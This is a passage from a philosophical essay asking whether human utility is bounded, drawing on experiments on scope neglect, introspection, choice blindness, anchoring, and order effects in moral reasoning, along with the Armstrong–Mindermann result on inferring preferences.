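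Experiments on population ethics show that people can go wrong even with populations they can imagine, and that thinking longer can change their answers. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People cared about both the total and the average welfare of a population. They even thought it better to add suffering people to a world of people who were even worse off, because this raised the average. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the higher total. This suggests that reflection makes people pay more attention to numbers, as critics of the refusal intuition would expect. It doesn't suggest that they would keep doing so indefinitely, since a bounded agent also cares about totals.

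### "100 and 102"

Mennen's gamble, a choice between 10^100 lives for certain and a 10% chance of 10^102, led to an exchange about this problem. The reader who would tentatively have taken the gamble said that people's quick, automatic thinking replaces the two populations with the numbers 100 and 102. People may realise that one population is a hundred times larger, but on his account their sense of how different the outcomes are comes from the exponents, which are close together. If so, refusing the gamble isn't evidence of anything deep about morality.

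Something similar happens with other scales. Shen and Urminsky (2013) point out that people should consider both the number and the unit in a figure such as "110 decibels", but often don't know how much the unit stands for. A concert at 110 decibels seems like it should be 10% more intense than one at 100, but it is ten times as intense because the scale is logarithmic. Similarly, the exponents in 10^100 and 10^102 differ by only 2%, but the second number is 100 times as large as the first.

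The reader's explanation accounts for people's refusal of the gamble better than the other findings about how people handle numbers. With the 10% chance weighted at 19%, the gamble is worth about 19 times as much as the sure thing if the larger civilisation feels a hundred times as good as the smaller. If it feels only ten times as good, as the square-root curve implies, the gamble is still worth nearly twice as much. But if it feels only 102/100 times as good, as the reader's explanation implies, the gamble is worth about a fifth as much, and people refuse. Even then, they would accept the gamble for a large enough prize, which at these weights is about 10^540 lives.

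Mennen answered that biases and preferences are deeply intertwined in people, and no objective test separates them. He accepted that scope neglect is an error in most situations, and said he usually listens to arguments for correcting it. But he couldn't accept that he should take a 90% chance of destroying everything to try to make the population a hundred times larger, after "already winning pretty decisively". He thought that when a preference is held this firmly and the arguments against it are this weak, it is hard to deny that it is partly a real preference, even if similar thinking is a mistake elsewhere.

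His reader asked what "winning" meant, since the one-time achievements a civilisation that size would presumably make, such as solving a famous problem in physics, seemed trivial next to 10^100 lives. Mennen agreed and said he had meant the lives themselves. This makes his view clearer but harder to defend. If he had cared about achievements that a second civilisation couldn't repeat, he would have had a reason to expect levelling off that didn't depend on his reaction to the gamble. Instead, he has to rely on how firmly he holds the preference.

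Firmness is weak evidence, because people can hold firmly to scope neglect too. The students who preferred to save refugees in the smaller camp had just agreed that the number of lives was the same. But seeing the options side by side led most students in the study of diseases to rank them by lives saved. Mennen and his readers have compared the two civilisations side by side and know that one is a hundred times the size of the other, but many still refuse. Their refusal is some evidence against the reader's explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because people can know a ratio without feeling it.

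A simple way to test the explanation is to describe the gamble without exponents. People would choose between one vast, happy civilisation for certain and a 10% chance of a civilisation a hundred times as large, with extinction otherwise. If they had refused the original gamble because 102 sounds close to 100, some should now accept. Most would probably still refuse, because a 90% chance of extinction is frightening however the sizes are written.

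But this raises a different difficulty for Mennen, since people may refuse to gamble with lives at any scale. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The expected number of survivors is the same, but 72% chose the sure thing. When another group saw the same options described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. So people are often cautious with lives even when the numbers are easy to grasp, and their caution can depend on the wording.

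Caution of this kind would make people refuse Mennen's gamble without any ceiling near 10^100. To separate the two explanations, suppose the choice is always between n lives for certain and a 10% chance of 100n, with none otherwise. An agent with u(n) = n/(n + k) takes the sure thing only if

n/(n + k) > 0.1 × 100n/(100n + k), which simplifies to n > k/10.

With k = 10^100, it gambles at every ordinary scale and starts to refuse only when n passes 10^99. Someone who already refuses to risk 100 lives for a 10% chance of 10,000 would need a k below 1,000 on this account, and so would hardly care about large groups at all. It is more plausible that they dislike risking lives they could save for certain. The explanations predict different patterns of choice:

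| Explanation | 100 lives, or a 10% chance of 10,000 | 10^100 lives, or a 10% chance of 10^102 | The same vast numbers, described as "a hundred times as many" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling with k = 10^100 | Gamble | Refuse | Refuse |
| Attachment to lives saved for certain | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Hearing the exponents as 100 and 102 | Gamble | Refuse | Gamble |

Mennen uses familiar probabilities, so his case avoids the objection that people can't understand tiny chances, but a single refusal at 10^100 is consistent with all three rows. The pattern in the first row would be better evidence for his view. If a person gambles with hundreds of lives but stops at astronomical numbers, however the numbers are written, they aren't just being cautious or misreading exponents. Their utility might still be unbounded, for example linear up to some enormous population and logarithmic after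 that, but scope neglect wouldn't easily explain their preference.

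## How much introspection reveals about what we value

During his exchange with Christiano about unbounded utility, Nate Soares asked himself why possible universes with 3↑↑↑3 happy people don't dominate his choices. When he introspected, he found something like a question about how anyone could learn that 3↑↑↑3 people depended on their choice, along with doubt that any one action is more likely than another to do that much good. He didn't find certainty that such universes don't exist, or a sense that utility stops growing at cosmic scales.

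Soares thought his utility might be bounded, but he didn't want to mistake that guess for understanding. He imagined somebody in Las Vegas offering him a St. Petersburg game. His first thought was that the money would run out too soon, but the offer still seemed suspicious when he imagined a world where every prize could be paid. He could think of two reasons. Perhaps it eventually becomes impossible to have twice as much fun, or perhaps nobody can ever reliably double the fun in the region they can affect. Introspection revealed his suspicion, but not whether the problem was the value of the prizes or the chance of getting them.

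Christiano reported something different when he compared a universe of size 10^20 with an equally simple one of size 10^30. He thought he might care twice as much about what happens in the larger one, or perhaps only 1.000001 times as much, but certainly not 10^10 times. The bounded function with k = 10^100 doesn't fit this report, because it makes the larger universe almost exactly 10^10 times as valuable. If Christiano is right about himself, his concern levels off at a much smaller size than that function does.

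Soares's failure to find a ceiling is only weak evidence that he has none. Someone whose utility levels off around 10^100 lives has never faced a choice in which the levelling off mattered, so there may be nothing for them to feel. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of finding no ceiling if their idealised values have one, and a 95% chance if they don't. Starting from even odds, a report like Soares's should lower your credence in a bound only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%. (These figures are invented.)

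### Invented reasons

Soares was also explaining his own behaviour, and people can be confidently wrong when they do that. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this account, when people say why they did something, they mostly apply general theories about what causes what, as an onlooker would.

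Researchers in a shopping mall pretended to carry out a consumer survey and asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to the popular summary *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

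Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. A shopper who moves along the row and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse will end up with the last pair, and can truthfully say that its position wasn't a reason. Position effects also vary. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani note in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that people choosing among identical things are said to favour either the middle or the right. Some of Nisbett and Wilson's other evidence is hard to check. They relied on unpublished data and gave no statistics for their claim about how people explained their tolerance of electric shocks after taking a pill.

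Choice blindness is a more striking demonstration. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the original experiment in 2005. People looked at photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People objected in only 13% of these trials, as Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) recount in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

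Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, then tried this with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). When people turned the page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard, so that two of the statements they had rated now said the opposite. Someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of emails might now appear to have wanted to permit it. The researchers asked people to read out their answers and explain them.

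People corrected fewer than half of the reversed answers, and 69% of them let at least one pass. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Even when people had originally answered at the end of the scale, they left 31% of the reversals uncorrected. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. The researchers found no overall difference between general principles and views on current controversies, though they had expected the principles to be easier to reverse.

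Other experiments find choice blindness at varying rates. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 107 of 264 manipulations. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people corrected 61% of the altered answers, although 72% of participants missed at least one of three. But some people notice a change without saying so at the time. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10% of adolescents spoke up at once, while more than half said afterwards that they had noticed.

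Grassi and colleagues tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and a computer swapped the result in 8 of 30 trials. They objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened, but afterwards picked out 84%, including most of those they had let pass. Their pupils widened at swaps whether or not they objected. Nine of the ten people who never objected had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. The result was weaker with black-and-white faces, where people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't objected to.

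This casts some doubt on the original experiment with faces, and less on the moral survey. After the survey, Hall and colleagues gave people several chances to say that something had seemed wrong, and few did. Still, people can forget how they answered a questionnaire and yet have a view on the question. The moral survey does show that arguing fluently for a position is poor evidence that you hold it because of that argument. Someone who refuses the stranger and explains that nobody could deliver so many lives, or that there is a limit to how much lives can matter, may have thought of the explanation after refusing.

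### When people do know

Psychologists have also found that people understand some of their choices well. In the main studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), each participant made a hundred choices between two homes or two films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the participants' choices.

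The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. To find out whether people were merely inferring their weights from their own behaviour, the researchers showed other participants all of someone's choices and paid them for guessing that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers apparently knew something that their choices didn't reveal. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

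This is good evidence against the idea that people have little insight into how they choose, but the conditions were favourable. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they had a hundred recent choices to draw on. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's questionnaire ratings of their own insight didn't predict who would do well. This is a reason not to defer to people just because they sound certain about the shape of their utility function.

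Researchers using this method also need choices to check the reports against. If someone says that kitchens matter twice as much to them as traffic when choosing a home, a researcher can look at which homes they picked. There is no comparable record of choices for someone who says that a universe of 10^30 people matters no more than one of 10^20.

People may misjudge their feelings as well as the causes of those feelings. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel argued that people are often wrong even about their current conscious experience. For example, many people think they see most of the scene in front of them clearly, but if they look straight ahead while slowly moving a playing card in from the side, they can't tell its suit until it is surprisingly close to the centre. Schwitzgebel also describes denying that he is angry about having to do the dishes,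 even though his wife can see the anger in his face.

People can misjudge how much of a room they see clearly, so they can also misjudge whether an imagined utopia has stopped getting better. They can discover the first mistake by trying to identify a playing card at the edge of their vision. Nobody has found a similar test for the feeling that further improvements hardly matter, which may reflect declining value or just tiredness from imagining one improvement after another.

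### Hidden values or constructed ones

The discussion so far has treated introspection as a faulty way to measure values that already exist, but people may partly construct their values when someone asks about them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who questioned whether people have such definite values. He wrote that "our goals themselves are ambiguous," and thought people flatter themselves when they say that they know what they want and just can't express it.

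The best-known evidence for this comes from Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. But nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They ranked the products sensibly, but an irrelevant number influenced how much they would pay for them.

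Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak ones when they used common goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that they couldn't distinguish from chance. People may therefore have firmer values for familiar things than the keyboard result suggests. But this may not extend to unfamiliar things that nobody trades, such as a civilisation of 10^100 people.

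The two readings lead to different predictions about where people would put a ceiling on the value of a longer life. Suppose researchers asked some people whether a thousand years of life would be as good as any longer life, asked others the same about 10^50 years, and then asked everyone at what point extra years would stop mattering much. If people had their values all along, the number in the first question should make little difference once they had thought carefully. If they construct the answer, those who first heard the larger number should put that point much later, even though everyone still ranks longer lives above shorter ones.

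That result would undermine claims about where the ceiling is, and therefore any particular value of k. It wouldn't show that people lack a view about whether there is a ceiling, because they could consistently say that no prize is worth pursuing at an arbitrarily small chance of success, even if their other answers were arbitrary.

The difference matters for idealised values too. If people's values are hidden, reflection should help to uncover them, and Soares and Christiano are each making a guess that could be wrong. If people partly construct their values, Soares's suspicion may not yet be a view about utility. It could become the belief that huge prizes are always improbable, or a limit on how much they matter, depending on which idea he developed. Carlsmith's suggestion that people create some of their values by choosing would then describe an ordinary part of thinking about large numbers.

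### What finitely many choices leave open

Even perfect self-knowledge about every choice a person has made would not reveal whether their utility is bounded. Suppose their choices fit an unbounded utility function u. They have made finitely many choices, each between lotteries with finitely many possible results, so only finitely many outcomes have come up. Let M be the highest utility that u gives to any of those outcomes, and m the lowest. Now define a new function v by cutting u off at these values:

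- v(x) = M if u(x) is above M
- v(x) = m if u(x) is below m
- v(x) = u(x) otherwise.

The new function v is bounded, and it gives every outcome that has come up the same utility as u does. Every lottery the person has considered therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, so v fits their choices as well as u does.

The cut-off makes all outcomes above M equally good, but a smoother version avoids this. Above M, replace u with

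M + c(u − M)/(c + u − M),

where c is any positive number. This starts at M, keeps increasing with u, and never reaches M + c. (The same can be done below m.) If c is enormous, the new function is almost indistinguishable from u far beyond anything the person has ever considered.

The argument also works in the other direction. Take the bounded function n/(n + k), and suppose that no choice has involved more than N lives. A function that matches it up to N and then rises in a straight line is unbounded but fits the same choices.

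Including lotteries with infinitely many results doesn't help much either, so long as their expected utilities are finite. As the cut-offs move outwards, each lottery's expected utility under v approaches its expected utility under u. So if the person strictly preferred one lottery to another in each of finitely many choices, cut-offs far enough out will preserve all of those preferences.

A general disposition, or a principle that covers every case, could distinguish the functions. Yudkowsky's claim about every possible lifespan N is such a principle, and people who say that no number of lives would persuade them to pay the stranger are stating the opposite one.

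But do people's minds contain such a principle? Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. What makes it true that you meant addition rather than quus? Your dispositions don't obviously settle this, because some numbers are too long for you to take in, so you have no disposition to give their sum.

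Most people are still sure that they mean addition, and their procedure of carrying digits from column to column works for numbers of any length. A person who values each life equally has a comparably simple rule. Someone who refuses the stranger usually has no such rule, but has a strong reaction to the offers they have imagined and a sense that larger ones would be no different. That sense may express a settled principle, or it may be a prediction about their future reactions. If it is a prediction, it covers only the numbers they will ever consider, even if it is right about all of them.

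### Beliefs or values?

Choices also depend on what people believe, so observing more choices may not reveal what people value. In 2003 Yudkowsky proposed that a person's volition is what they would decide if they kept their utilities but had accurate probabilities. Wei Dai replied that for any pair of utility and probability functions, infinitely many other pairs produce the same preferences between choices. If so, nobody can objectively split a person's preferences into values and beliefs and then correct only the beliefs.

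The stranger's offer shows how this happens. Suppose one agent thinks the stranger has a fixed chance q of delivering any number of lives N, and values N lives at N/(N + k). A second agent has linear utility and values them at N/k, but thinks the chance is only qk/(N + k). The expected gains are

q × N/(N + k) = qN/(N + k) for the first agent, and

qk/(N + k) × N/k = qN/(N + k) for the second.

The two products are equal for every N, so if the agents also put the same value on five dollars, they accept and refuse the same offers. Once N is much larger than k, the second agent's probability falls in proportion to 1/N, as it does under the leverage penalty. In this sense, Mennen's and Yudkowsky's explanations of the refusal divide the same product differently between probability and value.

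The division matters once somebody corrects the agents' beliefs. With k = 10^100, five dollars are still worth about 10^−103 to both agents. Suppose the true chance that the stranger will save a googolplex of people is 10^−110. The bounded agent should still refuse, because its expected gain is below 10^−110. The linear agent should pay, because a googolplex divided by 10^100 and multiplied by 10^−110 is still enormous. So two agents who behave the same way now would want opposite things if they had better information.

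A side bet on the stranger's honesty can tell the two agents apart only if a dollar is worth the same to each agent whether or not he is honest. In that case, the linear agent should demand longer odds, because it thinks he is much less likely to be telling the truth about a large N. But if the linear agent values every prize (N + k)/k times as much in a world where the stranger can deliver, it will accept the same side bets as the other agent. (Its utilities in the other worlds need a slight adjustment so that its probabilities still add up to 1.) Savage's theory recovers a single set of probabilities from preferences only by assuming that a consequence has the same value in every state of the world.

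Yudkowsky (2003), in *Constructing volition*, answered that he wanted to look inside people's heads as well as at their choices, find the systems that produce their decisions, and ask which parts behave like utilities and which like probabilities. He gave the example of somebody choosing between two spinners. The first is one-tenth red and wins them chocolate ice cream if it lands on red. The second is nine-tenths red and wins them vanilla if it lands on red. Somebody who chooses the first might prefer vanilla and hold very odd beliefs about spinners, but almost anyone would guess that they prefer chocolate. He expected their brain to contain separate estimates of how likely each spinner is to land on red and how much they would enjoy each flavour.

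This is a reasonable reply about ice cream. He conceded that he hadn't looked into the result Dai mentioned, and that the two kinds of part would overlap. The overlap is likely to be worst where the question about a ceiling arises. When Soares imagined the game in Las Vegas, nothing in his reaction marked it as a doubt about the prize or about the odds. A scan of his brain might show a single feeling of suspicion that was both.

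Even stating the odds, as Aumann and Mennen do, doesn't remove the problem, because we still have to assume people believe the odds they hear.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Even if we knew exactly what a person believed, their choices would still depend on how well they reason from their beliefs and values to an action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* because some researchers want machines to learn what people value by watching them.

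They describe a person with two components. A reward function R specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a "planner" turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and wants to work out the reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. So whatever policy an observer follows on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

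It is tempting to dismiss such planners as absurdly contrived and prefer the simplest explanation. The paper's main contribution is to show that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Once you have a description of the behaviour, three strange explanations need hardly any extra information:

- The person values nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and their planner is perfectly rational.
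- The person values not doing what they do, and their planner always picks the worst option.

We can also take any sensible pair of reward function and planner, reverse the reward function, and have the planner treat every reward as its opposite. The behaviour is unchanged, and the description is barely longer. So we can't use simplicity even to distinguish someone who loves life from someone who hates it and is consistently wrong about how to get what they want.

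A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to contain a lot of detail about human error. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of Ariely's experiment, in which people's social security numbers influenced the prices they would pay. The explanation has to give the size of this effect and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this part of their case is mostly qualitative, and they state it as a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" language for measuring the length of a description, since somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

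Their model restricts rewards to between −1 and 1, so it wasn't designed to test whether value has an upper limit, but the one-line proof doesn't depend on that restriction. People can't avoid the problem by stating what they value, because speaking is also behaviour. A person who says "my utility is bounded" may be reporting a value or making a mistake, and an observer needs some view about which reports to trust.

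### What could break the tie

At least four combinations of values, beliefs and reasoning lead a person to keep the five dollars at every stake, if the starting probability is low enough:

| Values | Belief about the stranger | Reasoning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded | Small, fixed chance that he is honest | Sound | Refuse |
| Linear | Chance falls as fast as the offer grows | Sound | Refuse |
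| Linear | Small, fixed chance | Scope neglect: concern stops rising with the number | Refuse |
| Linear | Small, fixed chance | Treats a tiny chance as zero | Refuse |

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing between such explanations requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasoning well. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree about it, which means people must already share some of these assumptions.

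An obvious candidate is charity, the assumption that people make as few mistakes as possible. On this assumption, someone who refuses the stranger after careful thought probably has bounded values. But charity needs a limit. Applied to the shoppers in the mall, it would imply that they value stockings on the right. Without any limit, it would imply that people value doing exactly what they do and never make mistakes.

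Another possible assumption is that a response is an error if the same person has it in another case where they agree it is an error. Most people who compare two rescues accept that saving ten times as many patients is about ten times as good. If their concern still levels off in that case, and levels off in the same way for the stranger's offer, the same habit probably explains both. This would be evidence against a ceiling as the reason they refuse the offer, but not evidence that there is no ceiling.

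Yudkowsky's proposal to look at the mechanism also relies on an assumption about what counts as a value. Suppose neuroscientists found that a person's refusal disappeared whenever the neuroscientists suppressed the brain's response to being cheated. The refusal would then look like a response to dishonesty, unless one thinks that reluctance to be cheated is itself one of the person's values. The experiment could identify what produced the choice, but someone would still have to decide whether to call it a value, a belief or a bias.

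People also agree least about what counts as a mistake in the cases where agreement would help most. Nearly everybody thinks it's a mistake to let your social security number determine what you pay for a keyboard, but Mennen and his readers couldn't agree on whether it was a mistake to turn down his gamble.

The remaining option is to let the person decide. A response counts as an error if they would give it up after understanding where it came from and what it commits them to, and as part of their values if they would keep it. Idealising subjectivists favour this assumption, and it doesn't require an observer to infer values from behaviour. But it replaces a question about what a person's mind contains now with a prediction about what they would endorse later, and introspection gives them no special access to that.

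## Whether the intuitions would survive idealisation

Premise 4 of Mennen's argument is the prediction that people who refuse the stranger would still refuse after learning more and thinking consistently for long enough. The stranger is a poor test of this, because a fully informed person would know whether he was lying. A gamble with stated odds, like Aumann's, is a better test. Suppose someone believes the odds and turns the gamble down at one in a million, however good the prize. Would a better informed and more reflective version of them turn it down too?

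### Reasons to expect a change of mind

Reflection changes how people respond to numbers. Most students in the study of diseases ranked treatments by lives saved once they could compare them directly. Caviola and colleagues found that prompting people to reflect also strengthened their preference for the population with the higher total welfare. David Reinstein, who summarised two independent evaluations of that work, called it a strong start that needs follow-up. If thinking harder makes people care ten times as much about ten thousand lives as about a thousand, perhaps thinking harder still would make them care a hundred times as much about 10^102 lives as about 10^100.

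But this trend doesn't favour unbounded utility over a high ceiling, since the bounded agent with k = 10^100 would make the same correction. The experiments do count against the claim that people's reactions to numbers generally survive reflection.

A better reason to expect revision is that people respond differently to similar choices when they are described differently. One of Mennen's readers noticed that people take the "astronomical waste" argument at least slightly more seriously than the stranger's offer. According to that argument, the future could contain so many people that even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction is worth more than large and certain benefits today. Like the stranger's offer, it asks people to give up something of real value for a small chance of a vast good. The reader thought that people resist the stranger partly because they recoil from any way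 of deciding that others could exploit so easily.

Someone who accepts the first argument and refuses the stranger has to find a relevant difference or change one of the verdicts. The difference may be that the chance of preventing extinction is far larger than the chance that the stranger is honest. But then the person is objecting to the stranger's odds, and might accept a vast prize at better ones.

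### Reasons to keep the refusal

The reader who favoured a bounded function because it stays closest to normal needs some way to measure distance from normal. The linear agent and the bounded agent with k = 10^100 are equally normal in their everyday decisions. If we judge by reactions to imagined cases instead, paying the stranger is a large departure from normal, but so is refusing every possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which the reader did not count.

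Yudkowsky has a more general principle in favour of keeping one's values, which Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* explains with a story about heat. Imagine a species that values warmth for its own sake, and whose scientists discover that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. The species could despair that the universe contains no "real" warmth, or it could conclude that this motion is what it has valued all along. Yudkowsky recommends the second response as a default. On his view, if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should start by feeling the same way about what it consists of.

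So learning that your reluctance to gamble consists of neurons firing is no reason to give it up. But the refusal intuition is still open to doubt, because it may depend on misjudging a number and it contradicts other attitudes that people hold, including the love of life without limit. The default protects those attitudes too.

A complication in the same essay fits the refusal better. Suppose the species had always used one idea of warmth for both fireplaces and chili peppers. Once it learned that these are hot in different ways, it would no longer be obvious which kind of heat it should go on valuing. Soares's suspicion of the game in Las Vegas may similarly combine "nobody could deliver this" with "this wouldn't be worth so much". After separating the two, he might find that all his reluctance came from the first and disappears when he believes the odds. Or some might remain, and that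 would be much better evidence of a ceiling than the original suspicion.

Reflection could also give a reason for a ceiling that doesn't depend on the refusal. Soares can't decide whether running an identical copy of the same happy people in a simulation is nearly useless or twice as good. Suppose exact repeats add nothing and, as a guess, that 10^30 bits are enough to record everything a person ever experiences. Then there are at most 2^(10^30) different lives, or about 10^(3 × 10^29). A googolplex is far larger, so nearly all of the stranger's googolplex of lives would be repeats. Value would stop growing once every possible good life existed.

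Christiano isn't drawn to counting distinct experiences, and thinks the versions he can imagine have some crazy consequences. Mennen doesn't want a sharp line between "the same" and "different", because a long chain of barely distinguishable experiences can connect two that are nothing alike. He would let the value of an experience shrink as similar ones accumulate. One of his readers found this appealing for a simulated person, but not for a pig on a factory farm, which doesn't care that other pigs are suffering in the same way and wants its own suffering to stop. The argument is therefore more convincing as a limit on how good things can get than on how bad they can get.

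Even if the argument for bounded utility is right, it wouldn't justify the refusals. Suppose an agent values different lives equally up to a limit of 10^(3 × 10^29), and values five dollars as much as a thousandth of a life. If the offer is large enough, this agent will pay the five dollars unless the chance of the offer being honoured is below roughly one in 10^(3 × 10^29). Yudkowsky's example of a small probability, with a string of zeros as long as the Bible, is far larger than that. The agent also takes Mennen's gamble, because it values 10^102 different lives a hundred times as much as 10^100. So people could still have bounded utility after reflection, but give up the refusals that first made them suspect a bound.

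### One person, three results

Suppose a woman called Joan has three attitudes:

- **Refusal.** She wouldn't exchange a long and happy life for a chance of one in a thousand or less of any prize.
- **Small risks.** Whatever gamble she holds, she would accept a 0.1% cut in her chance of winning if the prize became good enough.
- **Transitivity.** She is sure that "better than" is transitive.

Beckstead and Thomas show that she can't keep all three. After 6,905 exchanges of the second kind, a guaranteed life has become a chance just below one in a thousand. Each exchange looks like an improvement, so by transitivity the last gamble is better than the life she began with, and she refuses to believe that.

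But any two of the attitudes are consistent with each other. So if Joan considers them one at a time and drops any that contradicts the ones she has already kept, she will always drop whichever she considers third.

| Joan settles first on | She then gives up | Her values are now | How she explains the attitude she gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal and transitivity | Small risks | Bounded | She wasn't noticing how small losses add up |
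| Small risks and transitivity | Refusal | Unbounded | She couldn't grasp how good the prize was |
| Refusal and small risks | Transitivity | Intransitive, with no utility function | She had trusted a rule after trying it on only a few easy cases |

(The first two rows assume that she also meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions.) Each version of Joan has the same information, makes no logical mistake and approves of the result. Each can also give a respectable account of why the attitude she abandoned had seemed right.

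A more sensible Joan would drop the attitude she is least sure of. The order then makes no difference as long as her confidence in each attitude stays fixed. Suppose she is 95% sure of transitivity, 80% sure about small risks and 75% sure of the refusal. She gives up the refusal. But if she happens to spend the first evening thinking about Aumann's gamble, and this raises her confidence in the refusal to 85%, she gives up small risks instead and ends up with a ceiling. A shift of ten points reverses the answer. (The percentages are invented.)

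It is then unclear what "Joan's idealised values" refers to, which is Carlsmith's indeterminacy problem on a small scale. One could count only what every version of her agrees on. They would all save two people rather than one, but they disagree about whether value is bounded, so "Joan's idealised values are bounded" would be neither true nor false. One could instead say that her values are one-third bounded, since two of the six possible orders lead to each result, but nothing makes the six orders equally authoritative. Or Joan could choose a way of reflecting and stand by what it produces. Mennen's conclusion doesn't follow just because one idealised Joan has bounded values.

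The essay on rescuing values allows for this. An agent that knows it is confused may have more than one consistent state available, and wanting to be consistent isn't enough to decide between them. Arbital adds that people can't rewrite their own minds, which is perhaps lucky. Someone who adopts one of these states as an ideal still has the old feelings and can change their mind. Joan might give up the refusal and find a few days later that the final gamble looks as terrible as ever.

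### What people do when they reflect

Carlsmith guesses that the result of someone's reflection depends a fair amount on where they start, but he regards the extent as an empirical question. The experiments closest to this question concern the order in which people consider moral cases.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave hypothetical moral scenarios to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the scenarios affected people's judgments by a similar amount in all three groups. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, on which harming somebody as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who first read about diverting a runaway vehicle towards one person to save five, 62% went on to endorse the doctrine,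 compared with 46% of those who first read about pushing someone into the vehicle's path. As with Joan, the case a person considered first influenced the principle they ended up with.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). In this study, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics rated similar cases. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the rest.

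In the trolley problem, 24% of people rated pushing and switching as equally bad or good when they read about the switch first, compared with 45% when they read about the push first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, including philosophers who claimed expertise on the problem or said they had already had a stable opinion about it. Reflection did change people's verdicts. Those instructed to reflect gave the two cases the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. But reflection didn't detectably reduce the effect of the order.

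The study also included versions of Tversky and Kahneman's choice between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving them all, a choice much closer to Mennen's gamble. Of the philosophers, 32% gambled when the descriptions mentioned how many people would be saved, and 79% gambled when the descriptions mentioned how many would die. Reflection didn't noticeably reduce this effect either. A philosopher who thinks carefully about Mennen's gamble and turns it down may therefore still be responding to its wording.

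The evidence that order affects principles is less consistent. In the follow-up, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading about the switch first and 62% after reading about the other case first, so the earlier difference had disappeared. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that order influences moral philosophers' verdicts on cases. Joan's example depends on the stronger claim that order still matters after a person has looked for principles and revised them.

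Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested whether reflection has any effect at all. *On Second Thought* reports five experiments with more than 1,800 people on well-known puzzles about knowledge and the reference of names. In one puzzle, Wanda glances at a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers deny that she knows what time it is, while other people are divided. The researchers encouraged reflection in four ways. They made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds, promised others double pay for a correct answer, told others that they would have to justify their answers, and gave others a mathematical puzzle first.

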